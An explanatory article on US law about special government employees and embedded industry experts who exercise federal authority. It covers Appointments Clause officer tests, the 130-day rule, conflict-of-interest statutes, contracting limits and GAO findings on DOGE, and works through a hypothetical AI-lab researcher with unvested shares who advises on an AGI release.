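# Special government employees and embedded industry staff who exercise governmental authority

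## Who may exercise federal power: officers, employees and outsiders

Special government employees are people whom a United States federal agency takes on for temporary duties, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. "Embedded industry staff" is a looser term for people who work inside an agency while keeping pay, equity or a right of return at a private company. Agencies use both for expertise they lack. Many of these people only give advice, but some exercise governmental authority, and American law is unsettled about when they may. The question drew wide attention in 2025 through disputes over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order.

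The relevant rules come from the Constitution, ethics statutes and procurement policy, and it is easy to lose track of which of these a complaint is about. Suppose the government has its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. A researcher on leave from an AI lab runs the project's safety testing. She has unvested shares in the lab, which she has been promised but does not yet own and could still lose. After the tests, she advises that the system is safe to release, and a cabinet secretary signs the release decision on her advice.

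On paper the decision belongs to the secretary. Whether anyone can look behind the signature depends first on what the researcher is in law.

### Five kinds of people

The secretary, like other department heads, is a principal officer, the highest rank below the President. The President nominates principal officers, and the Senate must consent. An inferior officer also holds significant power but must work under the real supervision of a principal officer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, describes a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that judges at the patent office had been acting as principal officers. Nobody above them in the executive branch could review certain of their decisions. The Court remedied this by giving the office's director discretion to review those decisions, without requiring him to review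 every one.

Almost everyone else on the federal payroll is an employee in the constitutional sense. A special government employee can be either an officer or an employee, because the 130-day label determines which ethics rules apply, not constitutional status.

An adviser's opinions bind nobody, but advisers can become officers without any change in their daily work if Congress gives their advice legal force. This happened to the members of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that recommends health screenings and similar measures. Before 2010 they were not officers, because their recommendations had no legal force. Then Congress required private insurers to cover certain services that the panel recommended. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held in 2025 that the members were inferior rather than principal officers, because the health secretary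 could remove them at will and block their recommendations.

*Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), a memorandum by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concludes that a typical government contractor is not an officer because it has no governmental power. A contract does not exempt someone who does have that power. Congress could not, for example, hire a firm to supervise the Justice Department and then argue that no Attorney General's office existed. The memorandum recounts that in 1806 Representative John Randolph proposed that the House treat every contractor as an officer, which would have barred contractors from sitting in Congress. The House rejected the proposal, and one member objected that it would make an officeholder of anyone who sold the government anything. To distinguish officers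 from employees, the memorandum cites a 1918 Attorney General's opinion, under which a person who performs a function of government is an officer, while one who "merely renders assistance to another in the performance of those functions" is an employee.

The researcher could join the project as an officer, an employee, an adviser or a contractor and do much the same work at first.

### The Appointments Clause

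These ranks matter because of the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution. Under the clause, the President nominates officers and appoints them "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate". This rule covers ambassadors, other envoys, consuls, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" whose appointment the Constitution does not arrange elsewhere, and whose offices "shall be established by Law". As an exception for lower ranks, Congress "may by Law vest the Appointment of such inferior Officers" in "the President alone", "the Courts of Law" or "the Heads of Departments".

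Congress creates offices and the President, usually with the Senate, fills them. The list of people who can appoint an officer is deliberately short, so that the public can find out who made a bad appointment. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that Congress can impeach an officer and bar that person from holding office again. It also recounts an early case of the problem that the Appointments Clause addresses. When President Washington learned that a private citizen had been taking part in treaty talks at Buffalo Creek, he wrote in protest, "Who is Mr. Rosencrantz?" He wanted to know on whose authority the man had been there.

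The Clause makes someone answerable for choosing a person, but it does much less to make anyone answerable for a particular decision. In the hypothetical, the President and the Senate answer for the choice of secretary. If a personnel office hired the researcher, nobody on the Constitution's list of appointing authorities answers for choosing her. That is lawful if she is an employee but not if she is an officer.

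### The two-part test

The Constitution does not define "officer," but the courts have developed a two-part test. To be an officer, a person must both hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law.

Raymond Lucia sold a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, accused him of misleading clients with his slides. An in-house judge heard nine days of testimony and argument, imposed $300,000 in penalties and barred Lucia from the investment industry for life. Lucia objected that SEC staff had picked the judge, which only the commissioners could lawfully do.

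The Supreme Court ruled for Lucia in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the agency's judges were officers. They held career appointments to posts that Congress had created by statute, and they had "nearly all the tools of federal trial judges". They took testimony, ruled on evidence and could exclude a defiant lawyer from the case. Had they been ordinary employees, Kagan wrote, the Appointments Clause would not have governed who appointed them. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else.

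In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from importers who had disputed the customs value of their goods and asked for a second appraisal. By statute, a government appraiser then sat with a "merchant appraiser", a private trader whom the customs collector chose for his knowledge of that kind of merchandise. Importers could not challenge the resulting valuation in court unless there was fraud or the appraisers had exceeded their powers. Although the merchant appraiser shared in a final decision that cost people money, the Court held that he was not an officer because he served for one case and his position was "without tenure, duration, continuing emolument [pay], or continuous duties".

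The merchant appraiser is the figure in these cases most like the AI researcher. Officials brought him in from the trade because he understood the goods. But his job ended after one valuation, whereas the researcher runs a testing programme.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) gives three factors for judging whether a temporary position counts as continuing: whether the duties would continue if someone else took over, whether the position is more than fleeting, and whether the duties are more than incidental. The office calls these only guideposts, but a federal appeals court had already used them in 2022 to decide that certain court-appointed special prosecutors held continuing posts. On this approach, the length of the researcher's own stay matters less than whether the project would have to replace her when she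 left, as it presumably would a head of safety testing.

Her authority is harder to judge. If she only reports results, she looks like an adviser, but the secretary's signature does not guarantee that she is one. The Court in *Lucia* relied on *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), which concerned junior judges of the US Tax Court. One had conducted a 14-week trial over $1.5 billion in alleged unpaid tax and drafted an opinion, which a regular judge then adopted. The junior judge could not issue the decision but was still an officer because of the discretion he used in running the trial. By analogy, a researcher who can compel a company to hand over a model, or shut a team out of the project for ignoring her test rules, may hold significant authority before the secretary signs anything. A researcher who designs tests and writes memos probably does not. The analogy is imperfect because a trial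 judge has power over the parties, while a tester may have power over nobody.

Concurring in *Lucia*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the founders used "officer" for any federal civil official with an ongoing duty under a statute, however minor, including the clerks who kept records. He also explained that the Constitution limits who may appoint officers as a way of "giving the public someone to blame" for bad appointments. On his reading, the researcher's status depends on whether Congress wrote her job into law, regardless of how much influence she has.

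The test covers positions "established by law", but the Supreme Court has never squarely decided what follows when someone exercises significant authority from a position that no statute creates or authorises. That issue is now before the lower courts in the DOGE cases.

### Work that only the government may do

Procurement policy addresses the same concern by limiting which tasks contractors may perform. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy kept that definition in its Policy Letter 11-01 of 2011 and added two tests. Work qualifies if it is governmental by nature, such as arresting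 people or sentencing them to prison. It also qualifies if it requires discretion that commits the government to one course among several, unless existing rules guide the choice and officials oversee it. Giving advice normally falls outside the definition, but the office warned that a contractor's work can come so close to the finished product as to "effectively preempt" the official's decision. It said approval must not be a "rubber stamp" by people who cannot evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it. The basic prohibition survived a September 2025 rewrite of the federal purchasing rules. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that agency heads must still ensure that no contract gives such a function to a contractor.

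The rubber-stamp warning fits the invented case very well but may not apply to it. The policy reserves work for federal employees, so it restricts the researcher only while she is a contractor. Once the agency swears her in, even as a temporary employee, the policy no longer bars her from the work. She still runs the same tests, holds the same shares and has the same advantage in knowledge over the secretary. The procurement office was cautious because contractors "may not be motivated solely by the public interest" and may not be subject to the controls on federal staff. A government title does bring ethics rules with it, but it does not help the secretary understand the tests.

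An outsider also could not enforce the policy letter against the agency if she stayed a contractor, because the letter by its own terms creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone may object to the researcher's role on any of four grounds. The first is appointment, or whether a person with the constitutional power to do so put her in the post. The second is loyalty, or whether she serves the public or, in part, the lab whose shares she is waiting to receive. The third is the government's competence, or whether it could judge the system's safety if she went back to the lab tomorrow. The fourth is refusal, or whether the secretary could have said no in practice as well as in law.

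A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. If she gives up the shares, her loyalty is easier to trust, but the secretary understands the tests no better. If the President nominates her and the Senate confirms her, her appointment is sound, but she still owns all the shares. Competence and the ability to refuse are the hardest pair to distinguish, because an official who cannot check a recommendation will find it hard to reject. But a secretary with no technical staff can still be cautious and decline to sign, and one with fifty engineers may face a deadline that rules out refusing.

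People answer these questions in four ways. Some think an official's approval is enough. On this view, the secretary had the legal power to decide and used it, so the decision is the secretary's, whatever the researcher contributed. Others think whoever really decides must be properly appointed, because otherwise any President could give power to an unconfirmed favourite and find an official willing to sign. A third group sees divided loyalty as the main danger and would object to the researcher's shares even if her appointment were flawless. A fourth would bring more people like her into government, because a secretary with no expert on staff has to take the labs' word for what their systems can do.

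## Special government employees: the 130-day status and its ethics rules

If the agency takes the researcher on for 100 days of work, she will almost certainly be a special government employee (SGE). This status relaxes some of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws that bind other federal staff, so she can test AI systems for the government while staying on the lab's payroll. Congress created the category in 1962. According to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive-branch ethics programmes, Congress wanted some restrictions on temporary experts but thought the government could not get the expertise it needed if they had to give up their private careers.

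### The definition

Section 202(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines an SGE as "an officer or employee" of the executive or legislative branch, an independent agency or the District of Columbia who meets certain further conditions. An SGE can therefore hold real power, though the Justice Department lawyers who first explained the 1962 law did not expect this to happen often. They wrote in a memorandum, reprinted in the Code near the statute, that SGEs usually lack "official responsibility", meaning direct authority to approve, block or otherwise direct government action. Congress did not write that expectation into the definition, so an agency can designate someone who runs a programme as an SGE, as well as someone who attends two meetings a year.

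The duties must be "temporary", but they can be full-time or intermittent. The researcher could work 100 days in a row or two days a week for fifty weeks. She can be an SGE "with or without compensation", so turning down a government salary does not exempt her from the ethics laws.

Most of the confusion concerns the 130-day limit, which applies to days of work, not days since the appointment began. Congress dropped the limit for a few cases, such as independent counsels, who count as special government employees however long they serve.

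### Counting the days

Any part of a day counts as a whole day. In 2005 the Defense Department asked the Office of Legal Counsel to let agencies count hours instead, so that eight one-hour phone calls on different dates would add up to one day of service. The department pointed out that agencies could now pay consultants by the hour, and that the government's personnel office applied the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity, to SGEs only while they were on duty.

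The Office of Legal Counsel's *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007) concludes that part of a day counts as a full day. "Day" ordinarily means a calendar day, and Congress used the same word in the same provisions for the 365-day period. President Kennedy told agencies to count this way less than four months after the 1962 law took effect, and the executive branch had done so ever since. Eight phone calls on eight separate days therefore count as eight days of service. The Defense Department had asked only about a 60-day threshold in two of the conflict-of-interest sections, but the office noted that the same counting rule had always applied to the 130-day limit.

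A week before that opinion, Robert Cusick (2007), the director of the ethics office, set out conditions in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* under which an agency need not count a day on which an SGE did something insubstantial.

The 130-day limit applies to an estimate, because an agency has to classify someone at appointment, before anyone knows how many days that person will work. The 60-day threshold depends on the days the person has actually served in the past 365, and each department counts only the days served there. Someone who worked 60 days for the Energy Department and another 60 for the Commerce Department would not cross the threshold at either.

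### Must an SGE leave on day 130?

People often describe day 130 as the day an SGE must leave. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses similar language in a report on DOGE staff. *DOGE* (2026) states that Elon Musk, as an SGE, could perform temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any one-year period.

Section 202(a) only defines a term that other sections use. It contains no penalty and no instruction to dismiss anyone, so an SGE who works on day 131 commits no offence by doing so. The extra days do raise the question of which ethics rules apply. According to a summary of the SGE rules that the ethics office sent to agencies in 2000, a person whose work unexpectedly runs past 130 days remains an SGE for the rest of that 365-day period if the agency made its estimate in good faith. The agency should then reconsider the person's status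 before the next period begins.

That advice applies only to an honest mistake. If the agency expected 200 days of work from the start, the researcher never met the definition, and the ordinary rules applied to her from her first day. The advice is also not a court ruling, and the Office of Legal Counsel conceded in its 2007 opinion that courts might not defer to the executive branch's reading of a criminal statute.

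An SGE can also reach day 130 later than people assume. Someone who started on 20 January 2025 and worked every day would have reached it on 29 May, while someone who worked Monday to Friday would have reached it in mid-July. An agency can keep an SGE for longer as a regular employee, but that person then loses the lighter rules, including the freedom to take a private employer's pay for government work. The definition does not prevent an agency from using the same person for up to 130 days every year.

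### What the label changes

Five overlapping sections of Title 18 use the SGE definition. SGE status makes a large difference under some of them and almost none under others.

| Section | Regular employee | SGE |
|---|---|---|
| 203: pay for representing others | May not accept pay for representing a private party before the government, or a share of what someone else earns for doing so, where the United States has a stake in the matter | The ban covers only matters with specific parties, and only if the SGE has worked on the matter for the government, or if it is pending in the SGE's own agency and the SGE has served there for more than 60 of the past 365 days |
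| 205: representing others | May not act as agent or attorney for a private party in such matters, even unpaid | Same limits as under section 203 |
| 207: after leaving | May never represent others to the government on a specific-party matter they worked on. A two-year ban covers matters under their responsibility in their last year. Senior staff also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency | Same permanent and two-year bans. The one-year ban applies only to senior SGEs who served at least 60 days in their final year |
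| 208: financial conflicts | May not work on a particular matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of certain people and organisations close to them | Same rule, with an easier waiver for members of advisory committees |
| 209: outside pay for government work | May not accept pay for government work from anyone but the government | Does not apply |

Sections 203 and 205 restrict an SGE's work for private parties in matters before the government. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of a law firm partner who is also an SGE. If the partner has served no more than 60 days and has not worked on the matter for the government, the firm can represent a client before the partner's agency and the partner can share in the fee. From the 61st day, the partner can no longer share in fees from any matter involving specific parties that is pending before that agency.

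Sections 203 and 205 apply to SGEs only in matters that involve specific parties. If the agency is writing a general rule for all AI developers, these sections would not stop the researcher from arguing her lab's case to her own agency on one of her days off, though they would stop a regular employee. Section 208, however, could make it a crime for her to help write that rule in her government role.

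For a lab and its staff, the exemption from section 209 probably matters most, because it lets the lab keep paying the researcher her full salary for the days she works for the government. SGEs are also exempt from the limits on outside earnings that apply to some senior officials. People who aren't technical experts can have this freedom too. Reporting that the White House Correspondents' Association (2026) published with its awards describes a White House aide with SGE status who, according to people familiar with the matter, kept advising large companies, including Apple, on public relations.

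### Who sees the finances

Many SGEs have to report their investments, debts and outside jobs so that their agencies can manage conflicts of interest. Whether the public can read the report depends largely on the SGE's government pay. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) explains that SGEs file a public report if their pay is above the rate for GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, and the agency expects them to serve more than 60 days. An SGE on lower pay files a confidential report if the job involves decisions that could have an economic effect on someone outside the government. Either report is due within 30 days of starting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021) also allows a special waiver of public reporting.

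The confidential form also requires less detail than the public one. According to GAO, both public and confidential filers list their stocks and bonds, but only public filers must report each asset's value as a range, the income from it, and whether a spouse or minor child holds it.

Under these rules, an embedded researcher paid by the lab and not by the government will normally file a confidential report, although an official with a large government salary and no private employer would have to file a public one. Nobody outside the government will see her holding. The form also does not give the value of the shares, so the ethics official who reads it will have to ask whether they are worth $2,000 or $2 million.

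### Section 208 and the "particular matter"

Section 208, the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* provision, applies to SGEs by name. It makes it a crime for government employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advice and recommendations count as participation. The provision also covers the financial interests of the employee's spouse, minor children, business partners and private employer, and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating or has arranged a future job. Prosecutors do not have to show that the advice was biased or wrong. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

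The government's work has to affect the financial interest directly and predictably. GAO gives the example of an SGE whose company competes for federal transport contracts. Another agency considers borrowing the SGE for a post with access to sensitive data on the company's competitors. If the agency decided that this access would directly and predictably affect the SGE's finances, the SGE could not do the job while still working for the company without an exemption or a waiver.

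The reach of section 208 depends on what counts as a "particular matter". The narrowest kind involves specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or an application. The section also covers what the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) calls a particular matter of general applicability, which involves no specific parties but focuses on the interests of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". It does not cover policy aimed at a large and diverse group. Under the Standards of Ethical Conduct, the general rulebook for executive branch staff, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter because they focus on one industry, while a change in how the tax authority calculates depreciation is not, because businesses of every kind claim depreciation.

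A practical reason to exclude broad policy from section 208 is that almost every official pays taxes and expects a pension, so hardly anyone could work on those subjects if the section applied to them.

A rule that affects three or four AI labs falls well within the section. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a handout for ethics officials, starts with how narrow the focus of a matter is and then turns to whether the class it focuses on is distinct from the general population. Suppose the government requires safety tests for any model above a certain size, and only four companies train such models. The rule doesn't need to name them, because anyone in the field would know which companies it covers. If the trucking industry is a narrow enough class, then a group of four labs is too. A national AI strategy covering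 schools, electricity supply, scientific research and the job market would usually be too broad, though a chapter on licensing the largest models might itself be a particular matter.

Whether section 208 applies does not depend on how much money is at stake. A broad decision on electricity supply might raise a lab's value more than a small contract would, yet the section would cover only the contract.

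### Exemptions and waivers

An employee with a conflict can stay out of the matter, get rid of the interest, rely on an exemption or ask for a waiver. The exemptions for securities cover only small holdings in publicly traded ones, so shares in a private lab don't qualify, whatever their value. The Justice Department lists a limit of $15,000 for matters with specific parties. For matters of general applicability, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them.

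To get a waiver, the employee must disclose the whole interest to the official responsible for the appointment before working on the matter. That official must then decide, in writing, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Under the regulations, the official may consider the sensitivity of the matter, the importance of the employee's role in it, and the value of the holding relative to the employee's total wealth. Because relative wealth can count, $2 million in shares is easier to waive for a billionaire than for someone with far less wealth. The public can request a copy of the waiver.

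SGEs on federal advisory committees can get a waiver on easier terms. The appointing official may grant one if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict, so even a large holding does not necessarily disqualify a member. Another exemption lets committee members work on general matters that affect their employer as part of a class, but it does not cover stock they own in that employer. The researcher runs a testing programme and does not sit on a committee, so she has to meet the stricter standard.

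The official who decides on a waiver may badly want the employee's help. If the secretary appointed the researcher, the secretary (or a delegate) decides whether her shares are a problem. An ethics lawyer normally advises, but the appointing official makes the decision.

### The researcher's 100 days

Suppose the agency plans for the researcher to work 100 days and advise on one release decision. Her unvested shares are worth $2 million. Her lab supplied the model behind the government's system and will earn more if the system goes into use.

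At 100 days she qualifies as an SGE, 30 days under the limit. An hour's work on each of 30 Saturdays would use up that margin, because even an hour counts as a full day.

Without a waiver, she may not test this system for the release decision or advise the secretary on it. A 1% rise in the lab's value would make her shares worth $20,000 more. Unvested shares count because the prospect of gaining or losing money is enough to create a financial interest. She does not qualify for the small-holdings exemption, because the lab is not publicly traded and her holding is 133 times the $15,000 limit. If she goes ahead anyway, she will have broken section 208 by the time her advice reaches the secretary, and the secretary's signature will not undo the offence.

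A waiver would be hard to justify, because the official granting it would have to write that $2 million is too small to be likely to affect a salaried researcher's judgment about a decision that could change its value. The researcher would also need a waiver to help write testing rules for the three or four leading labs, since those rules are a particular matter too.

She could try to remove the conflict instead. If she sold vested shares, she would owe tax on the gain at once. Regular employees who sell to resolve a conflict can often defer that tax with a certificate of divestiture, but the tax code excludes SGEs. The Office of Government Ethics confirms that SGEs cannot get a certificate, although the Justice Department's summary suggests that they may be able to defer the tax. Giving up the shares would not be enough anyway, because she is still the lab's employee while on leave, and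 section 208 treats the lab's financial interests as hers. To advise on the release without a waiver, she would have to resign and give up any agreed right to return, and she would then no longer be embedded industry staff.

The case is less clear if her lab has no part in the government's system and only competes with it. Deciding whether to release one identified system is still a particular matter, so the question would be whether the release affects her lab directly and predictably. With only three or four leading labs, a powerful new government system could plausibly take customers from each of them. If the government planned to use the system only inside its own laboratories, the effect on her lab would be more speculative. In either case, a cautious ethics official would probably tell her to stay out of the decision or seek a waiver.

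From her first day, she may not represent her lab to the government about the release once she has worked on it, or use unpublished test results to benefit herself or the lab. Before her 61st day, she could represent the lab in an unrelated contract dispute with the same agency if she had not worked on that dispute for the government. After that she could not, but she could still represent the lab in an unrelated dispute at another agency. Sections 203 and 205 have a narrow exception for work under a government grant or contract if the agency head certifies that the national interest requires it and publishes the certificate.

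She may draw her lab salary throughout. She can teach government staff how to evaluate a model, as long as the lesson is not part of a particular matter that affects the lab, and she can advise on broad science policy. After her 100 days, she can return to the lab. She may never represent it to the government on this release, but section 207 does not stop her from helping colleagues prepare their case behind the scenes. An early version of the 1962 bill would have barred former officials from aiding or assisting in such matters, but the House Judiciary Committee struck those words.

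### How well agencies keep count

These rules depend on an agency knowing who its SGEs are and how many days they have worked. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2016) gives some reason to doubt that agencies do. In December 2014 the government had 40,424 SGEs, of whom 1,138, or about 3%, were experts and consultants who did not sit on federal boards. GAO examined this small group, to which the researcher would belong. Its size varied from about 3,100 in 2009 to about 500 in 2013.

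GAO examined five agencies and found that three had trouble producing reliable figures. The health department struggled to distinguish experts from board members and did not show GAO that it had fixed its data until June 2023. The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had misidentified some people and later corrected their data. At four of the five agencies, supervisors were generally responsible for tracking days of service, while the fifth allowed SGEs to track their own. GAO also read 23 of the ethics office's past reviews of agencies and found no problems specific to SGEs, so the weak records are not evidence that anyone broke the conflict-of-interest laws.

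GAO also told the Office of Government Ethics to find out whether other agencies had the same trouble. The office surveyed 135 agencies and published the results in *Special Government Employees Not Serving on Federal Boards* (2017). Forty-eight had employed an expert or consultant SGE in 2015, and 17 of those reported difficulties with their data, including the burden of tracking people by hand and poor coordination with personnel offices. The office concluded that the problems were not systemic, which is a generous reading when more than a third of the agencies concerned reported difficulties. The survey also covered how agencies recorded someone's status and told the ethics office about new appointments, but not how they counted days.

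GAO's 2026 report on DOGE found larger gaps. GAO identified 206 people who worked on DOGE's programme from positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. At least 27 had been SGEs, 26 at agencies outside that office and one, Musk, at the White House. GAO could not determine the SGE status of more than 150 others because agencies did not provide the information. The Executive Office did not provide financial disclosures or training records, and ten agencies had not provided theirs by late July 2026.

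Nine agencies provided some information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures with those agencies. Some who had not filed there were on loan and should have filed with their home agencies, so the number of missing filings does not show how many people broke the rules. After more than a year of work, GAO, Congress's auditor, could not determine which set of ethics rules applied to most of the people it had identified.

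Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House plans to scale back its use of special government employees, and that several prominent ones had left or were leaving by November 2026.

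## Bringing in outside experts by contract, consultancy or loan

An agency needs a legal way to hire someone, and calling that person a special government employee does not provide one. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the ways the government could bring in AI security experts during a crisis and finds significant limits in all of them. For the researcher in the invented case, the choice among them affects whether her lab can keep paying her, how long she can stay and whether she may make decisions herself.

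### The ban on personal-services contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, generally bars an agency from paying a lab for a researcher to work in the agency's offices under government direction, as if she were a federal employee. This arrangement is a personal-services contract, which an agency may sign only if a statute specifically allows it.

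According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Personal services contracts* section, these contracts are banned because they bypass civil service law. The government normally has to hire its staff directly, through competition or another civil service procedure. Without the ban, a manager could hire a favourite without competition and pay them more than the federal scale allows.

The main test of a personal-services contract is whether officials exercise "relatively continuous supervision and control" over the contractor's staff. Ordering a report and rejecting a bad one does not count. The FAR also lists six signs of such a contract: the staff work on government premises; they use mainly government equipment; their work contributes directly to the agency's mission; civil servants do comparable work there or at similar agencies; the agency can expect to need the work for more than a year;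 and officials have to direct the staff to protect the government's interests, keep control of the function or keep a federal official fully responsible for it.

Most of these signs would apply to the researcher. She would test models in the project's offices, on its computers, as part of a programme that will continue after she leaves.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the policy on inherently governmental functions, under which officials should watch contractors closely. The more closely officials direct the researcher, the more she looks like an employee. The agency can avoid the problem by buying a finished test report and leaving the lab to manage its own staff, but then it relies on a report its officials may be unable to check.

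### How the 2025 rewrite changed the test

The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, released new wording for service contracts on 25 September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban and the reason for it but drops the six signs. A contract is now for personal services if the government supervises or controls the contractor's staff as if they were employees, "or appears to do so". Continuous supervision of several workers is often a key indicator, but contracting officers have to use their judgment.

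The new wording also directs agencies to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors whose work supports government decisions. Contractor staff must generally identify themselves as contractors in meetings, and their documents must disclose who wrote them. Agencies may not use advisory contracts for policy-making, decision-making or managerial work that is the direct responsibility of their officials.

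Losing the list probably makes little difference to the researcher, since officials would still supervise her day to day. It matters more in borderline cases, where a contracting officer or an auditor has fewer concrete facts to look for.

The six signs were still in the codified regulation in the version that took effect on 13 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* explains that agencies first adopt the new wording through "class deviations", standing permissions to depart from the codified text. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has approved one for service contracts, and PubKGroup, a procurement news service, carries a report that many agencies, including the Defense Department, have adopted the rewrite. For now, the test that applies to a contract depends on which agency signs it.

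### Experts and consultants under section 3109

The best-known exception to the ban is section 3109 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Employment of experts and consultants; temporary or intermittent* (2011). It lets an agency head obtain the services of experts or consultants for up to a year, or intermittently for longer. An agency can use section 3109 only if Congress has authorised it to do so in an appropriation or another statute. A 2023 staffing instruction from HHS, the federal health department, notes that the Food and Drug Administration had no such authorisation.

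Section 3109 lets an agency contract with an expert or appoint the expert as a temporary federal employee. The American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority* explains that nobody can be both a contractor and an appointee at once. An appointee can be an SGE, but a contractor cannot, because contractors are not federal employees.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether an agency may sign such a contract with an individual. In 2009 GAO called the law "unsettled", partly because the section also requires the government's personnel office to write rules for employing experts, which might imply that agencies should appoint them. The American Bar Association article treats that doubt as outdated. The statute covers contracts with "experts or consultants or an organization thereof", and the personnel rules expressly exclude contracts. The GAO report also found that the National Institute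 of Standards and Technology, which now houses the government's main centre for testing AI models, had signed such contracts with individuals.

Pay is normally capped at the top of the ordinary federal scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025 before any local supplement. Congress can raise the cap for particular agencies, as it has for urgent homeland security needs.

Part 304 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the authority of appointed experts and consultants. Under *§ 304.101 Coverage* (2019) and the sections that follow it, an agency may not appoint an expert or consultant "to make final decisions on substantive policies", to do managerial or supervisory work, or to serve in the agency's chain of command, for example by approving payments or personnel actions. An expert may still lead the team on the specific project they were hired for. An agency also may not use these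 appointments to fill a post that requires presidential appointment, although it may take on a nominee as a consultant while the nomination is pending.

These restrictions do not apply to someone who works under a section 3109 contract, as the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) confirms in its *Expert and Consultant Pay* guidance. The FAR's separate limit on advisory contracts restricts many of the same things.

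The ban on final decisions is easy to satisfy formally. The researcher complies if she runs the tests, writes the recommendation and lets the secretary sign it, even if nobody else at the agency understood her work.

Another restriction may make that situation more likely. GSA's *Appointment of Consultants to FACA* guidance, which deals with advisory committees, repeats the government-wide rule that consultants may not do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. The rule protects civil servants' jobs, but it means that an agency with its own model testers would struggle to justify appointing the researcher to test models. The appointment would be easy to justify at an agency with no testers, which would also be the least able to check the researcher's work.

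The time limits depend on the work schedule. Under the HHS instruction, a full-time expert can do the same job for up to two years. Part-time and intermittent experts can be reappointed every year if they work no more than 130 days or 1,040 hours in each. Unlike the similar SGE limit, this one controls reappointment and allows agencies to count hours. Someone on a strictly intermittent schedule, with no regular working days, can have an appointment with no end date.

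### The Defense Department's wider power

The Defense Department can use section 3109 if the services are advantageous to the United States and the department cannot adequately provide them itself. The U.S. Code's *Authority to procure personal services* provision also gives the department a broader power to make personal-services contracts for work outside the United States, and for direct support of defence intelligence, counter-intelligence or special operations. The contracting officer must ensure that the services are urgent or unique and that the department cannot practicably get them any other way. Section 3109, including its one-year limit and pay cap, does not apply to these contracts.

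This power could matter for AI because the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. A 2026 executive order has the agency's director decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, a nonprofit that places experts in government. If the government based its AGI testing at the agency, the department could plausibly hire the researcher under a contract that most civilian agencies could not sign.

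### Working without pay

The researcher might not want a government salary, since her lab pays her more, but unpaid work for the government is generally illegal. The Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending money that Congress has not approved, forbids officials to accept voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The ban is meant to keep volunteers from billing the government later.

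The American Bar Association article distinguishes voluntary services from "gratuitous" ones, which an agency may accept if the person signs a written agreement before the work starts giving up any claim to payment. A person cannot waive a particular salary to which a statute entitles them. Experts and consultants can waive all their pay because it has a maximum rate but no minimum.

An unpaid expert can keep a private salary. Section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, exempts anyone who serves the government without compensation, including people who work too many days to be SGEs. The lab could therefore pay the researcher for a full year of government service. Section 208 would still bar her from matters that affect the lab's finances.

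The Institute for Law & AI cites an inspector general's audit of unpaid experts at the Federal Trade Commission. The commission had nine such positions in the 2021 financial year, up from two in the previous two years. The inspector general found that the commission had no documented process for finding candidates, and recommended a written agreement for each appointment setting out the person's duties. Nine positions at one agency cannot show how common this problem is, but they illustrate how someone inside an agency chooses these experts without the open competition that civil service laws normally require.

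### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets an agency borrow someone who keeps a job elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* provisions list the eligible lenders: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, associations of state and local governments or their officials, and certain nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

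Companies are not on the list. The Act's stated purpose is to move staff between the federal government and other governments, universities and "other organizations", and Congress's definition of that last group leaves out businesses. The exclusion also prevents a company from lending staff to an agency that regulates it or buys from it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, even a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission in its charter, cannot lend staff under the Act. The institute suggests that Congress consider admitting companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence.

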